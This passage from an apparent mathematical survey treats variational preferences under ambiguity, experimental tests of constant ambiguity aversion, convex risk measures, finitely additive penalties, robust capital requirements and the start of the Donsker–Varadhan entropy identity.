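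The tolerance example shows why one act is rarely enough to determine a prior's penalty. The prior with a 1/4 chance of black has a penalty of 0.05. The bet on black with a winning utility of 1 has a certainty equivalent worth 0.267 and an expected utility of 0.25 under this prior, so it shows only that the penalty is at least 0.017. With a winning utility of 0.6, the two figures are 0.20 and 0.15, and the bound equals the penalty. The first bet gives a lower bound because the chooser relies on a more pessimistic prior at higher stakes.

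### Ball's proof

The original proof is long and uses the theory of niveloids, which are monotone, translation-invariant functions. Ball proves the same result using no functional analysis beyond the Hahn–Banach theorem.

The proof first shows that ordinary independence holds for constant acts. Suppose x and y are equally good constant acts, but ½x + ½z is better than ½y + ½z for some constant act z. The weak axiom lets us replace z with x, so x is better than ½x + ½y. It also lets us replace z with y, so ½x + ½y is better than y. Then x is better than y, which contradicts the assumption that they are equally good. The usual utility theorem then gives u, and we can scale it so that its range includes [−1, 1].

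As in the maxmin case, continuity gives every act a certainty equivalent, and monotonicity makes its utility a function I of the act's list of utilities g. The list λg is a mixture of g with the constant 0, and it is exactly as good as the constant I(λg). Let r = I(λg)/λ. By monotonicity r lies between the lowest and highest entries of g, so some lottery has utility r. We can therefore write

λg + (1−λ)0 ∼ λr + (1−λ)0.

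The weak axiom lets us replace both zeros with any constant k in the range of u, which gives

I(λg + (1−λ)k) = I(λg) + (1−λ)k.

Certainty independence would put λI(g) in place of I(λg). The weak axiom thus delivers translation invariance without positive homogeneity.

Proving concavity takes more care than before. Uncertainty aversion applies to lists of equal value, so the argument from quasi-concavity adds a constant to one list until the two values match. If there is a best prize, the raised list may not belong to any available act. Ball therefore begins with lists that lie slightly inside the range and have values close together, so that a small shift is enough to make the values equal. This proves concavity over short distances. A function on a line segment that is concave near every point is concave on the whole segment, and continuity extends the result to lists that contain the best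 or the worst prize.

Now fix a list g strictly inside the range. The points on or below the graph of I form a convex set, and the Hahn–Banach theorem supplies a linear function ℓ with

I(h) − I(g) ≤ ℓ(h − g) for every available list h.

This is the tangent plane from the case of finitely many priors. Because g can move a little in every direction, monotonicity and translation invariance again make ℓ an expectation under some probability Q, possibly only finitely additive. The inequality becomes

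I(h) ≤ E_Q[h] + ( I(g) − E_Q[g] ), with equality at h = g.

The constant in brackets is the penalty on Q. Under certainty independence, scaling g up and down would force this constant to be 0, which is the maxmin case.

Define c(Q) as the supremum of I(h) − E_Q[h] over all available lists h. The sum E_Q[g] + c(Q) is then never below I(g), and for g inside the range the probability just found makes the two equal. If g contains the best or the worst prize, it lacks room to move in every direction, so we use the probability Q found for the shrunken list tg, with t slightly below 1. At g, the sum exceeds I(g) by

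(1−t)E_Q[g] + I(tg) − I(g),

which tends to 0 as t approaches 1. The infimum of the sum is therefore I(g), and some probability attains it because the set of probabilities is compact and c is lower semicontinuous.

### Extending the value beyond the available acts

Without the uncertainty aversion axiom, the remaining axioms still imply that I is a niveloid on the available lists of utilities, as Xia recounts from the 2006 paper. Extending a niveloid to all bounded lists requires that the difference in value between two lists never exceed the largest difference between their corresponding entries. Translation invariance gives this bound directly if we can raise one list above the other, but the raised list may be out of range. We can again solve this by taking small steps, moving from g to h in n equal steps. Let d be the largest amount by which an entry of h exceeds the same entry of g.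 Each step raises no entry by more than d/n, so it raises the value by at most d/n, and n steps raise it by at most d. When n is large, the shifts are small enough to stay within the range.

So an extension always exists, but it need not be unique. Suppose there are two states, utilities run from 0 to 1, and the chooser values every available act at the average of its two utilities. No available act has the utilities (0, 3). The lowest extension assigns this list 0.5, the value of (0, 1), because we know only that (0, 3) is at least as good as (0, 1). The highest concave extension still takes the average, which gives 1.5.

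These extensions correspond to different penalties. If w is the probability of the first state, the smallest penalty is |w − 1/2|, and the minimum of 3(1 − w) + |w − 1/2| is 0.5, at w = 1. The largest penalty is 0 at w = 1/2 and infinite elsewhere, so the minimum is 1.5. More generally, for an expected-utility maximiser with prior P and utilities from 0 to 1, the smallest penalty on Q is the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest value of P(A) − Q(A) over all events A. So the same choices could come from a person who firmly believes P or from one who considers every prior but penalises each by its distance from P.

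This freedom disappears when the range of utilities is unbounded. If utilities have no upper limit, we can bring any bounded list within the range by adding a large enough constant. Choices determine the value of the shifted list, and subtracting the constant gives the value of the original. Every bounded list then has only one possible value, so the penalty is unique. The same argument works if utilities have no lower limit.

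When the range is bounded, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues take the smallest penalty to capture the chooser's attitude to uncertainty and the largest to identify the uncertainty she perceives. The priors where the largest penalty is finite, together with their limits, form the smallest closed convex set over which the minimum can be taken. She is sure that X is at least as good as Y, in the sense that she ranks X at or above Y however we mix both with the same third act, exactly when X has at least as high an expected utility as Y under every prior in this set. Nehring's doubt about the maxmin set applies to this reading too, since an attitude can shrink the set just as information can.

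### Comparing two choosers

In 2002, Paolo Ghirardato and Massimo Marinacci proposed a way to compare attitudes to ambiguity without measuring them. Ann is more ambiguity averse than Bob if, whenever Ann finds an act at least as good as some lottery with known odds, so does Bob. Applying this definition to constant acts shows that Ann and Bob must rank lotteries in the same way, so we can give them the same u.

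For variational preferences with matched utilities, Ann is more ambiguity averse than Bob exactly when c*_Ann(Q) ≤ c*_Bob(Q) for every Q. If she is more ambiguity averse, then by definition she never values an act more than Bob does. In the formula for c*, her certainty equivalents are therefore no higher than his, while the expected utilities are the same, so her smallest penalty is no higher than his at any Q. Conversely, a lower penalty can only lower the minimum, so she values no act more than he does. The utilities must match because doubling u doubles the penalty without changing any choice.

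The order has familiar rules at its extremes. If c is 0 at every probability, the chooser values each act by its worst state, and no variational chooser with the same u is more ambiguity averse. If c is 0 at one prior P and infinite elsewhere, she maximises expected utility under P. Every variational chooser is at least as ambiguity averse as some expected-utility maximiser, because a penalty with minimum 0 is zero at some prior and so is nowhere above the expected-utility penalty for that prior. A maxmin chooser's penalty is 0 on a set C and infinite outside it, so enlarging C makes her more ambiguity averse.

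Many pairs of choosers are not comparable. Suppose utilities are unbounded, and compare the chooser with the tolerance of 0.1 to a maxmin chooser who puts the chance of black between 4/15 and 2/5. Both value a bet on black at 0.267 if winning has utility 1. The maxmin chooser gives the bet a lower value if winning has utility 0.3 (0.08 against 0.10) and a higher value if winning has utility 2 (0.53 against 0.43). The maxmin chooser's penalty is the lower of the two near the central prior, where it is 0, and the higher at the extreme compositions, where it is infinite.

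Xia extends the comparison to preferences that violate uncertainty aversion. These preferences are represented by an optimistic self who chooses among several penalty functions. When each person's choices are represented by the largest possible collection of penalties, the person with the larger collection is less ambiguity averse.

### A separate penalty for each prior

A chooser may find it natural to attach a number to each scenario instead of designing a penalty over all mixtures. John, for instance, might trust some of his five heart-disease calculators less than others. Let k(θ) ≥ 0 be a handicap for the prior P_θ, with a larger number for a less trusted one, and use the aggregator

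Φ(g) = min_θ { g(θ) + k(θ) }.

For finitely many priors, substitute h = g + k in the conjugation formula:

α(μ) = sup_h { min_θ h(θ) − ∫h dμ } + ∫k dμ = ∫k dμ.

The supremum is 0 because an average is never below the lowest entry, and a constant h makes them equal. The penalty on weights is the average handicap under those weights. The penalty on a prior Q is therefore the lowest average handicap among all the ways of mixing the scenarios to produce Q:

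c(Q) = min { Σ_θ μ(θ) k(θ) : P_μ = Q }.

This function is the convexified version of k, the largest convex function that does not exceed k(θ) at any P_θ. It can be lower than k even at priors in the scenario set. Suppose there are three urn compositions, in which black has a chance of 1/6, 1/3 or 1/2, with handicaps of 0.1, 0.2 and 0. The middle composition is an equal mixture of the other two, whose average handicap is 0.05, so its penalty is also 0.05. With a handicap of 0.2, the middle composition never determines the value of an act, and any other handicap above 0.05 would give every act the same value.

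With handicaps of 0.1, 0 and 0.1, all three numbers remain. Each act's entry for the middle composition is the average of its two outer entries, so the rule is the smaller of that average and the lower outer entry plus 0.1. This is the rule with a tolerance of 0.1. Joining the three handicaps with straight lines gives its penalty, 0.2|1 − 3q|, where q is the chance of black.

Many economic models use a smooth penalty instead. In Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent's multiplier preferences, the penalty is a multiple of relative entropy. Strzalecki gives separate axioms for these preferences in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*.

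### Do attitudes to ambiguity stay constant?

Weak certainty independence implies that raising an act's utility by the same amount in every state raises its value by that amount. Experimenters call this testable property constant absolute ambiguity aversion. Maxmin preferences also imply constant relative ambiguity aversion, meaning that scaling all utilities towards the worst outcome scales the value by the same factor.

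Baillon and Placido (2019), in *Testing constant absolute and relative ambiguity aversion*, tested both predictions with variations on Ellsberg's urn. Their basic urn held five red balls, five black balls and ten that were yellow or green in unknown proportion, with at least one of each. Subjects chose repeatedly between a bet on yellow that paid €30 and a known chance of €30. Their choices revealed the matching chance, which is the known chance they considered as good as the bet. If red also wins, the probability of winning rises by 1/4 whatever the mix of yellow and green, so the matching chance should also rise by 1/4. If red and black both also win, it should rise by 1/2. To test scaling, Baillon and Placido changed the number of balls of other colours. For example, removing the red and black balls doubles the probability of drawing yellow, so it should double the matching chance.

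The experiment at Erasmus University Rotterdam had 78 participants, with an average age of 21.5. Baillon and Placido removed eight who had chosen clearly worse options at least three times. For the remaining 70, adding winning colours raised the average matching chance by 0.02 to 0.04 more than predicted, so aversion fell as people became better off. Scaling a bet down lowered the matching chance by 0.01 to 0.03 more than predicted, which Baillon and Placido describe as decreasing relative aversion.

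They also classified each person, with a 5 per cent margin for error. Absolute aversion was constant for 29 people (41 per cent), decreasing for 31 (44 per cent) and increasing for 10 (14 per cent). Relative aversion was constant for 26 (37 per cent), decreasing for 34 (49 per cent) and increasing for 10 (14 per cent).

Replacing maxmin with a general penalty allows constant or increasing relative aversion but excludes decreasing relative aversion, which was the most common kind in the experiment. A variational I is concave with I(0) = 0, so I(λg) ≥ λI(g) for λ between 0 and 1. An act scaled down therefore keeps at least its proportional share of value, and it can keep more, as it does for the chooser with the tolerance. Combining the two classifications gives the following counts.

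| Absolute aversion | Relative aversion | Pattern consistent with | All 70 subjects | The 29 who were ambiguity averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant | Maxmin and variational | 18 | 4 |
| Constant | Increasing | Variational only | 5 | 3 |
| Constant | Decreasing | Neither | 6 | 3 |
| Decreasing | Any | Neither | 31 | 15 |
| Increasing | Any | Neither | 10 | 4 |

The penalty therefore accommodates only five people whom the maxmin rule does not. Among the 29 ambiguity-averse subjects, for whom these models are meant, it raises the number accommodated from four to seven. These counts are small and depend on the margin for error, but they suggest that the constant response to shifts is the more serious problem for both models.

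The theorem assumes expected utility for known probabilities, but Baillon and Placido's subjects seem to have distorted probabilities. On separate lotteries without ambiguity, they sought risk when the chance of the larger prize was 1/4 and avoided it when the chance was 3/4. Baillon and Placido calculated that even an extreme form of a standard distortion would bias the tests of shifts by no more than 5 per cent. A bias of that size could explain the average deviations, so the individual classifications are the stronger evidence. For people who distort probabilities, *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity* (Laeven and Stadje, 2023) adds a probability weighting function to the variational formula.

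Constant absolute aversion predicted most people's answers to within 10 per cent when the chance of winning rose by 1/2, but its predictions for a substantial group were off by more than that when the chance rose by 1/4.

These tests add utility, not money, and the two can have different effects for a risk-averse person. If u(x) = −e^(−ρx) with ρ > 0, extra wealth W multiplies every utility by e^(−ρW), so a change in wealth tests the response to scaling. A finding that richer people bear more ambiguity therefore does not by itself refute weak certainty independence. Baillon and Placido could classify how ambiguity aversion changed with wealth for 50 people whose attitude to risk did not change with wealth. Ambiguity aversion rose for 14 of them, stayed constant for 18 and fell for 18.

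Another experiment produced the same result for shifts but a different one for scaling. In *Ellsberg re-revisited*, Berger and Bosetti (2016) studied students at Bocconi University and policy makers at the 2015 United Nations climate conference. Two "experts" gave different assessments of the unknown composition of some urns, so subjects faced something close to a scenario set with two priors. From choices between these urns and known odds, Berger and Bosetti estimated attitudes to risk and to uncertainty about which expert was right. They found decreasing absolute and constant relative ambiguity aversion. Constant relative aversion fits the maxmin rule, but decreasing absolute aversion contradicts both maxmin and variational preferences.

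Experiments with losses raise a different problem. *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses* (Baillon and Bleichrodt, 2015) used stock index movements as a natural source of uncertainty. People avoided ambiguity for likely gains and unlikely losses, and sought it for unlikely gains and likely losses. This fourfold pattern is compatible with translation invariance, which links ambiguity aversion for a loss on an unlikely event to ambiguity aversion for a gain on its likely complement. But it conflicts with uncertainty aversion, which cannot accommodate a general preference for ambiguity when gains are unlikely, as the urn with ten colours showed.

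Weak certainty independence could still be good advice even though people violate it in the laboratory. But a person with a high guaranteed chance of winning may reasonably worry less about the unknown part, and can do so while still valuing every hedge. *Three representations of preferences with decreasing absolute uncertainty aversion* (Xue, 2012) axiomatises such preferences, which reduce to variational preferences when uncertainty aversion is constant.

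## Föllmer and Schied: convex risk measures and which probabilities are needed

Many experimental subjects violate translation invariance, but in finance the condition follows from defining risk as the cash a regulator requires a bank to add to a position. If the position already contains one more pound, the bank must add one pound less. The theory of convex risk measures starts from this condition and reaches the same dual formula as the theory of variational preferences. It also establishes when the formula needs probabilities that are only finitely additive.

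### Required capital

A financial position X gives a net payoff in money, X(s), in each state s. A regulator chooses a set A of acceptable positions. The required capital is the smallest amount of cash that makes X acceptable:

ρ(X) = inf { m : X + m is in A }.

Föllmer and Knispel place two conditions on A. A position that pays at least as much as an acceptable one in every state must also be acceptable, and large enough sure losses must be unacceptable. The function ρ is then a monetary risk measure, which means that it is monotone (a better position never requires more capital) and cash-invariant (ρ(X + k) = ρ(X) − k for every constant k). Conversely, the acceptance set of any monetary risk measure ρ consists of the positions with ρ(X) ≤ 0, and applying the formula to this set gives back ρ.

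Value at Risk, the measure banks use most, accepts a position if the probability of a loss is at most some level, say 5 per cent. Suppose a bond loses 100 with probability 4 per cent and otherwise breaks even, so it needs no capital. A portfolio made up of half this bond and half an identical, independent bond loses at least 50 with probability 7.84 per cent, so it needs capital of 50. Value at Risk can therefore penalise diversification. It also ignores the size of unlikely losses, since the single bond would need no capital even if it could lose 10,000.

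A convex risk measure avoids the penalty on diversification because its acceptance set is convex: any mixture of acceptable positions is acceptable. Cash-invariance then makes ρ itself convex, by the same shift that turned quasi-concavity into concavity. If we again treat each state as a prior, Φ = −ρ is a monotone, concave, translation-invariant aggregator of payoffs. Reversing the signs in the dual formula gives

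ρ(X) = sup_Q { E_Q[−X] − α(Q) }.

The minimal penalty α(Q) is the supremum of E_Q[−X] − ρ(X) over all positions X. It equals the largest expected loss under Q among acceptable positions.

Average Value at Risk, also known as Expected Shortfall, averages the losses in the worst 5 per cent of cases. Its penalty is 0 if Q multiplies no event's probability by more than 20, and infinite otherwise. For the single bond, Q can raise the probability of default from 4 to 80 per cent, so the required capital is 80. For the mixture, Q can raise the probability of a double default from 0.16 to 3.2 per cent and put the remaining 96.8 per cent on a single default. This gives a required capital of 51.6, so diversification now lowers the requirement.

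### From coherent to convex measures

Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath founded the axiomatic theory in 1999 with coherent risk measures, which are convex and positively homogeneous. Doubling a position therefore doubles the capital it requires, and the penalty is always 0 or infinite, as in the maxmin rule and Huber's earlier work. Heath (in a 2000 lecture), Marco Frittelli and Emanuela Rosazza Gianin, and Föllmer and Schied then independently dropped positive homogeneity. The actuaries Deprez and Gerber had already studied convex rules for setting insurance premiums in 1985. These rules are convex risk measures with the sign of the position reversed, but Deprez and Gerber did not have the dual formula.

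Limits on trading were one of Föllmer and Schied's reasons for the change. Suppose a bank may add a costless trade V from some convex set before the regulator computes its capital. The requirement becomes inf_V ρ(X + V). Substituting Y = X + V in the conjugation formula gives the new penalty

sup_{Y,V} { E_Q[−Y] − ρ(Y) + E_Q[V] } = α(Q) + sup_V E_Q[V].

The penalty on each probability rises by the highest expected gain from any permitted trade under that probability. If the bank can scale every trade up without limit, this gain is 0 or infinite, so a coherent measure stays coherent. If the size of trades is limited, the gain can take other values.

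For example, let a position pay m + s in one state and m − s in the other, and let ρ be the worst loss, −m + |s|. If the bank may buy or sell up to 0.1 units of a trade that pays 1 in the first state and −1 in the second, it needs capital of −m + max{0, |s| − 0.1}. The negative of this amount is the value that the urn chooser with a tolerance of 0.1 gives to the profile (m + s, m − s). The penalty is also the same, 0.1|2w − 1|, where w is the probability of the first state. A maxmin chooser who can hedge a small difference for free therefore makes the same choices as that variational chooser.

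When ρ is the worst loss, the bank wants the smallest amount of capital that, together with trading, rules out a final loss. Mathematicians in finance call this superhedging. Föllmer and Schied's theorem is closely related to the dual formula for superhedging under convex constraints.

### A robust version of Savage's representation

In *Robust Preferences and Convex Measures of Risk*, Föllmer and Schied (2002) work with Gilboa and Schmeidler's extension of Savage's theorem to a set C of probabilities, with no probability given in advance:

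U(X) = inf_{Q∈C} E_Q[u(X)].

Under the weaker axiom of Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini, a penalty is added to the expectation. *Robust preferences and robust portfolio choice* (Föllmer, Schied and Weber, 2007) reduces the cases with and without a penalty to the theorem on risk measures by writing U(X) = −ρ(u(X)), where ρ is convex if there is a penalty and coherent if there is none. Here ρ applies to utilities instead of money. Unless u is linear, an extra pound adds more utility in some states than in others, so −U(X) is not a capital requirement.

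To obtain one, Föllmer and Schied turn utility into a loss function, ℓ(x) = −u(−x), and accept a position if its expected loss is at most some level r under every probability in C:

ρ(X) = inf { m : E_Q[ℓ(−X − m)] ≤ r for every Q in C }.

If u is concave, ℓ and the acceptance set are convex. Since m must satisfy the condition for every prior in C, the robust capital requirement is the highest of the requirements under the individual priors.

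Suppose a position loses 1 if the ball from the urn is black. Let ℓ(x) = x²/2 for losses and 0 for gains, and let r = 0.01. If the chance of black is q, the required capital m solves q(1 − m)²/2 = 0.01. This gives 0.65 for q = 1/6 and 0.80 for q = 1/2, so the robust requirement is 0.80. Doubling the position raises the requirement to 1.80, more than double, because r is fixed and the bank can still leave only 0.20 uncovered. The risk measure is therefore not coherent, although it is convex.

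The dual formula gives the same number. For a single prior P, the penalty on Q is √(2r) times the root mean square, under P, of the density dQ/dP. A probability that makes black certain has density 2 on black if q = 1/2 and density 6 if q = 1/6, so its penalty is 0.20 in the first case and 0.35 in the second. When C contains both priors, the lower penalty applies. The expected loss is 1, so the formula gives 1 − 0.20 = 0.80.

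### When finitely additive weights are necessary

The general theorem provides an optimal probability for every bounded position, but this probability may be only finitely additive, and so may weights on an infinite scenario set. Two examples illustrate this, both with priors θ = 1, 2, 3, … and with Φ equal to the infimum of a profile's entries.

The profile g(θ) = 1/θ has infimum 0. Countably additive weights must give some prior a positive weight, so the average of g under them is positive. Finitely additive weights that give every finite set weight 0 attain the infimum, because for every k, all but finitely many values of g are below 1/k.

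An aggregator Φ is continuous from below if Φ(g_n) tends to Φ(g) whenever the profiles g_n increase to g at every prior. The infimum does not have this property. Let 1{θ ≤ n} be the profile with entry 1 for the first n priors and 0 for the rest. As n increases, these profiles increase to the constant profile 1, whose infimum is 1, but each of them has infimum 0.

Continuity from below would have ruled out the weights that the profile 1/θ needed. Suppose that Φ has this property, that Φ(0) = 0, and that μ has a finite penalty. Take sets of priors A_n that grow until they include every prior, and let 1_{A_n} be the profile that is 1 on A_n and 0 elsewhere. For every t > 0, the dual formula gives

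Φ(t1_{A_n}) ≤ tμ(A_n) + α(μ).

The left side tends to t, so the limit of μ(A_n) is at least 1 − α(μ)/t. Since t can be arbitrarily large, the limit is 1, so μ is countably additive. Some weights with a finite penalty always attain the minimum, and the argument shows that these weights are countably additive. Föllmer and Knispel also report the converse, that the risk measure is continuous from below if every probability that is only finitely additive has an infinite penalty.

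Countably additive weights may give the right value as an infimum even without continuity from below. They do so for the infimum of the entries, since we can put all the weight on each prior in turn. But they fail for the limit inferior, an aggregator that ignores any finite number of priors and takes the lowest value that the remaining entries approach. The limit inferior of t·1{θ > n} is t, whereas the average under μ is tμ(θ > n). If μ is countably additive, this average is less than t once n is large, and the gap grows without limit as t increases, so every countably additive μ has an infinite penalty.

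| Aggregator | Value of 1{θ ≤ n}, which rises to 1 | Value of 1{θ > n}, which falls to 0 | Result with countably additive weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with weights 2^(−θ) | 1 − 2^(−n) | 2^(−n) | A minimum |
| Infimum | 0 | 0 | An infimum that some profiles do not attain |
| Limit inferior | 0 | 1 | No representation |

### A reference probability and the Fatou property

The limit inferior cannot be written as an infimum of E_Q[X] + α(Q) over countably additive probabilities Q. It is not continuous from above, since its value stays at 1 while the profiles fall to 0. But for each fixed Q, the sum E_Q[X] + α(Q) falls to its limit as X does, so the infimum of these sums must also fall to its limit.

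Continuity from above is also sufficient if there is a reference probability P that determines which events are negligible. Suppose Φ gives the same value to any two positions that differ only on an event with P-probability 0. A probability Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P if it gives probability 0 to every such event. Föllmer and colleagues state that three conditions are then equivalent:

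- Φ(X) is the infimum of E_Q[X] + α(Q) over countably additive Q that are absolutely continuous with respect to P.
- Φ is continuous from above.
- Φ has the Fatou property: if a bounded sequence X_n converges to X with P-probability 1, then Φ(X) is at least the upper limit of Φ(X_n).

The Fatou property means that the capital required for a position is never more than the lower limit of the capital required for its approximations. A regulator who approximates a complicated position by simpler ones therefore does not end up with too little capital in the limit. The property holds if ρ depends only on the distribution of payoffs under P and the probability space is standard. It also holds if ρ extends to a finite convex risk measure on all positions with a finite mean.

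For each X to have a probability that attains the infimum, Φ must be continuous from below. Equivalently, for each number c, the densities dQ/dP of the probabilities with a penalty of at most c must form a weakly compact set. Under weak compactness, probability cannot keep moving to ever less likely events, as the weights do for the profile 1/θ. Average Value at Risk prevents this by capping the density. For instance, if prior θ has a reference weight of 2^(−θ) and no weight can exceed four times its reference weight, the minimum for 1/θ is 0.27, with weight 4·2^(−θ) on each prior from the third onwards.

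Some scenario sets have no reference probability. Suppose someone tosses a coin forever and the scenario set contains every possible bias. Each bias gives probability 1 to the sequences with its long-run frequency of heads. A reference probability would have to give positive probability to uncountably many disjoint events, which is impossible.

### Compact scenario sets

Compactness of the scenario set can replace the reference probability. For example, the possible biases of a coin form the compact interval from 0 to 1. If the profiles are continuous functions on a compact scenario set, every average of them is an integral under countably additive weights, by the Riesz representation theorem. The general theorem then gives a minimum over such weights. Continuity from below need not be assumed, because Φ is Lipschitz continuous and, by Dini's theorem, continuous profiles that rise to a continuous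 limit on a compact set converge uniformly.

Adding a limit prior, θ = ∞, makes the scenario set θ = 1, 2, 3, … compact. The profile 1/θ is 0 at the limit prior, so putting all the weight there attains the minimum. The profiles 1{θ ≤ n} are also 0 there, so as n grows they rise to a function that is 1 everywhere except at θ = ∞. This function is not continuous, so it is not among the profiles under consideration.

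In the urn, the expected utility of every act is linear in the chance of black, so all profiles are continuous. With infinitely many states, some profiles can be discontinuous. Suppose prior θ puts all its probability on the state 1/θ, and the limit prior puts all of it on the state 0. An act whose utility varies continuously with the state has a continuous profile. But a bet that the state is positive is certain to win under every prior except the limit, where it is certain to lose. Adding the limit prior lowers the bet's worst-case value from 1 to 0, so a modeller who adds such priors for mathematical convenience needs to check which acts they affect.

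Föllmer and Knispel give a condition called tightness for state spaces that are not compact. It requires an increasing sequence of compact sets K_n such that the capital needed for a position paying t on K_n and nothing elsewhere converges to the capital needed for a sure payment of t. Every bounded continuous position then has an optimal countably additive probability.

### Worst cases over several models

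Average Value at Risk needs a probability P to define the worst 5 per cent of cases, and a regulator may not trust P. After the financial crisis of 2008, Britain's Turner Review criticised excessive reliance on a single model. The obvious remedy is to compute the risk ρ_θ(X) under each prior in a scenario set and use the highest figure. Fadina and colleagues derive this rule from axioms in which the scenario set can vary. If adding priors never lowers the assessed risk, the risk over the whole set is at least the risk under each prior. If the risk over the set also never exceeds the supremum of these single-prior risks, it equals that supremum.

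Föllmer and Knispel show that if each ρ_θ is a convex risk measure with penalty α_θ, then their supremum is also a convex risk measure, with penalty inf_θ α_θ(Q). Similarly, the lower of two penalties applied in the robust requirement of 0.80 above.

Adding mixtures of the priors to the scenario set never changes the worst-case expected loss. It can raise the worst-case Expected Shortfall because, as Fadina and colleagues point out, Expected Shortfall is concave in the probability. Suppose one prior makes a loss of 1 certain, and another gives a loss of 2 with probability 1/4 and no loss otherwise. The average loss in the worst half of cases is 1 under either prior, but 1.25 under their equal mixture. The regulator must therefore decide whether mixtures count as scenarios.

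Uncertainty about the model also limits what an insurer gains by pooling contracts. Suppose each of n contracts costs the insurer 1 if an independent draw from the same urn, with replacement, is black, and the chance of black is either 1/6 or 1/2. Under each composition, Average Value at Risk per contract exceeds the expected cost by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The robust requirement per contract therefore falls towards 1/2, the higher expected cost. It never falls below 1/2, because pooling diversifies the draws but every contract depends on the same unknown composition. Föllmer and Knispel give a convergence result of this kind for a broad class of robust coherent measures.

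### Worst cases over positions

A bank may also be unsure of the position itself, for instance because it estimates the payoffs from poor data. Moresco, Righi and Pesenti (2026), in *Dual Representation of Robust Risk Measures and Uncertainty Sets*, attach a set u(X) of alternative positions to each X and study the worst case

R(X) = sup { ρ(Y) : Y in u(X) }.

Their theorem covers bounded positions and a convex risk measure ρ. Each set u(X) must be non-empty and bounded from below, and the sets must satisfy three conditions:

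- Adding a constant to X adds it to every member of u(X).
- If X pays at least as much as X′ in every state, each member of u(X) pays at least as much as some member of u(X′).
- Each member of the set for a mixture pays at least as much as the same mixture of some members of the two original sets.

The proof exchanges two suprema. For a fixed probability Q′, let g_{Q′}(X) be the highest expected loss under Q′ of any position in u(X). The conditions make g_{Q′} a convex risk measure, with a penalty β_{Q′}. Applying the dual formula first to ρ and then to g_{Q′} gives R the penalty

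α_R(Q) = inf_{Q′} { α(Q′) + β_{Q′}(Q) }.

If u(X) contains every position within ε of X in every state, then g_{Q′}(X) = E_{Q′}[−X] + ε. The penalty β_{Q′}(Q) is then −ε for Q = Q′ and infinite otherwise, so α_R = α − ε and R = ρ + ε, which means the bank holds ε more capital.

The adjustment is larger if the limit applies to the average size of the error. When the root mean square of Y − X under P is at most ε, the penalty on Q falls by ε times the root mean square of Q's density with respect to P. Average Value at Risk at 5 per cent allows a density of 20 on an event with probability 5 per cent, and the root mean square of that density is √20, or about 4.47. If P has no atoms, the required capital therefore rises by 4.47ε, because the whole error can fall in the worst 5 per cent of cases. Reducing the penalty in this way does not always give the minimal penalty. At Q = P the reduction is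 only ε, whereas the minimal penalty is lower by 4.47ε at every probability measure that Average Value at Risk allows, including P.

In general, the probabilities in this theorem may be only finitely additive. To obtain countably additive ones, Moresco and colleagues assume that ρ has the Fatou property and that u satisfies a similar condition. This condition requires that when positions converge with probability 1, their sets contain members that converge uniformly. It is so strict that even u(X) = {X}, which involves no uncertainty, can violate it. For example, the profiles 1{θ ≤ n} converge to 1 at every θ, but not uniformly. Moresco and colleagues note that a weaker form of convergence would be enough if the risk measures concerned have the Fatou property.

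The condition on mixtures is also restrictive. A bank may know the distribution of each of two positions exactly but not how they depend on each other. Each position then has only itself in its set, while the set for their mixture contains many possibilities. Moresco and colleagues conclude that uncertainty sets often grow under mixing, and they develop a separate dual representation for sets that do. Applied together with the usual duality for R, it leaves almost nothing. It requires R to be concave, and if R and ρ are both 0 at the zero position and each X belongs to its own set, then

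0 ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(−X) ≤ R(X) + R(−X) ≤ 0.

Both measures must then be linear and identical. But unknown dependence is less of a problem for R than for the sets. If ρ is convex and depends only on the distribution of payoffs, the requirement for an equal mixture of the two positions is never more than the average of their separate requirements, whatever their dependence.

### Averages over positions

Righi and Targino regard the worst case as too conservative, because it treats a tiny error and the largest possible one as equally serious. They average the risk over errors Z instead:

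R(X) = ∫ ρ(X + Z) dμ(Z).

The distribution μ covers errors up to a chosen size and can give small errors more weight. They assume that it is symmetric around zero and the same for every position. R is then a convex risk measure. For the penalty they also assume that the space of positions is a separable Banach lattice, which typically includes the positions with a finite mean but excludes the space of all bounded positions. By the symmetry of μ, we can write the penalty as

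α_R(Q) = inf ∫ { α(Q_Z) + E_{Q_Z}[Z] } dμ(Z),

where the infimum is over all measurable ways of assigning a probability Q_Z to each error so that the assigned probabilities average to Q.

With two states, let ρ again be the worst loss, and let the error be (ε, −ε) or (−ε, ε) with equal probability. Averaging over the errors gives the position (m + s, m − s) a capital requirement of −m + max{|s|, ε}, while taking the worst case over them gives −m + |s| + ε. Compared with ρ, averaging adds ε to the capital for a constant position and nothing once |s| exceeds ε. The penalty for the average at probabilities (w, 1 − w) is −ε(1 − |2w − 1|), which rises from −ε at equal probabilities to 0 when one state is certain. Averaging therefore does not preserve the coherence of ρ.

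Since ρ is convex and the errors average to zero, R is never below ρ. If ρ is the plain expected loss, the two are equal, so averaging adds capital only where ρ is curved. In Righi and Targino's numerical example, the worst-case risk grows in proportion to the size of the errors, while the averaged risk grows more slowly. But the averaged risk depends on the distribution of errors, so a bank that distrusts its model of payoffs must still trust a model of its errors. In another of their examples, where the distribution is not centred on the position, allowing larger errors lowers the risk from 1 towards 0.

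## Exponential aggregators and divergence penalties

With most penalties, a decision maker has to solve a separate minimisation problem for every act. But if the penalty is a multiple of relative entropy, the minimum has a closed form, the logarithm of an average of exponentials. This is much of the reason the penalty is popular in economics.

### The Donsker–Varadhan identity

Let μ be reference weights on the scenario set, which express how likely the chooser thinks each prior is to be right. The relative entropy of other weights ν to μ is

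D(ν‖μ) = Σ_θ ν(θ) log( ν(θ)/μ(θ) ),

with natural logarithms. It is infinite if ν gives weight to a prior that has none under μ. Because log x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1, relative entropy is never negative, and it is zero only if ν = μ. The identity holds for every bounded profile g and every γ > 0:

−(1/γ) log ∫exp(−γg) dμ = min_ν { ∫g dν + (1/γ) D(ν‖μ) }.

To prove it, write Z for ∫exp(−γg) dμ and define the exponentially tilted weights

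ν*(θ) = μ(θ) exp(−γg(θ)) / Z.

These weights favour priors under which the act does badly. Taking logarithms gives log(ν*/μ) = −γg − log Z, so for any ν with finite relative entropy to μ,

D(ν‖ν*) = D(ν‖μ) + γ∫g dν + log Z.

Dividing by γ and rearranging gives

∫g dν + (1/γ) D(ν‖μ) = −(1/γ) log Z + (1/γ) D(ν‖ν*).

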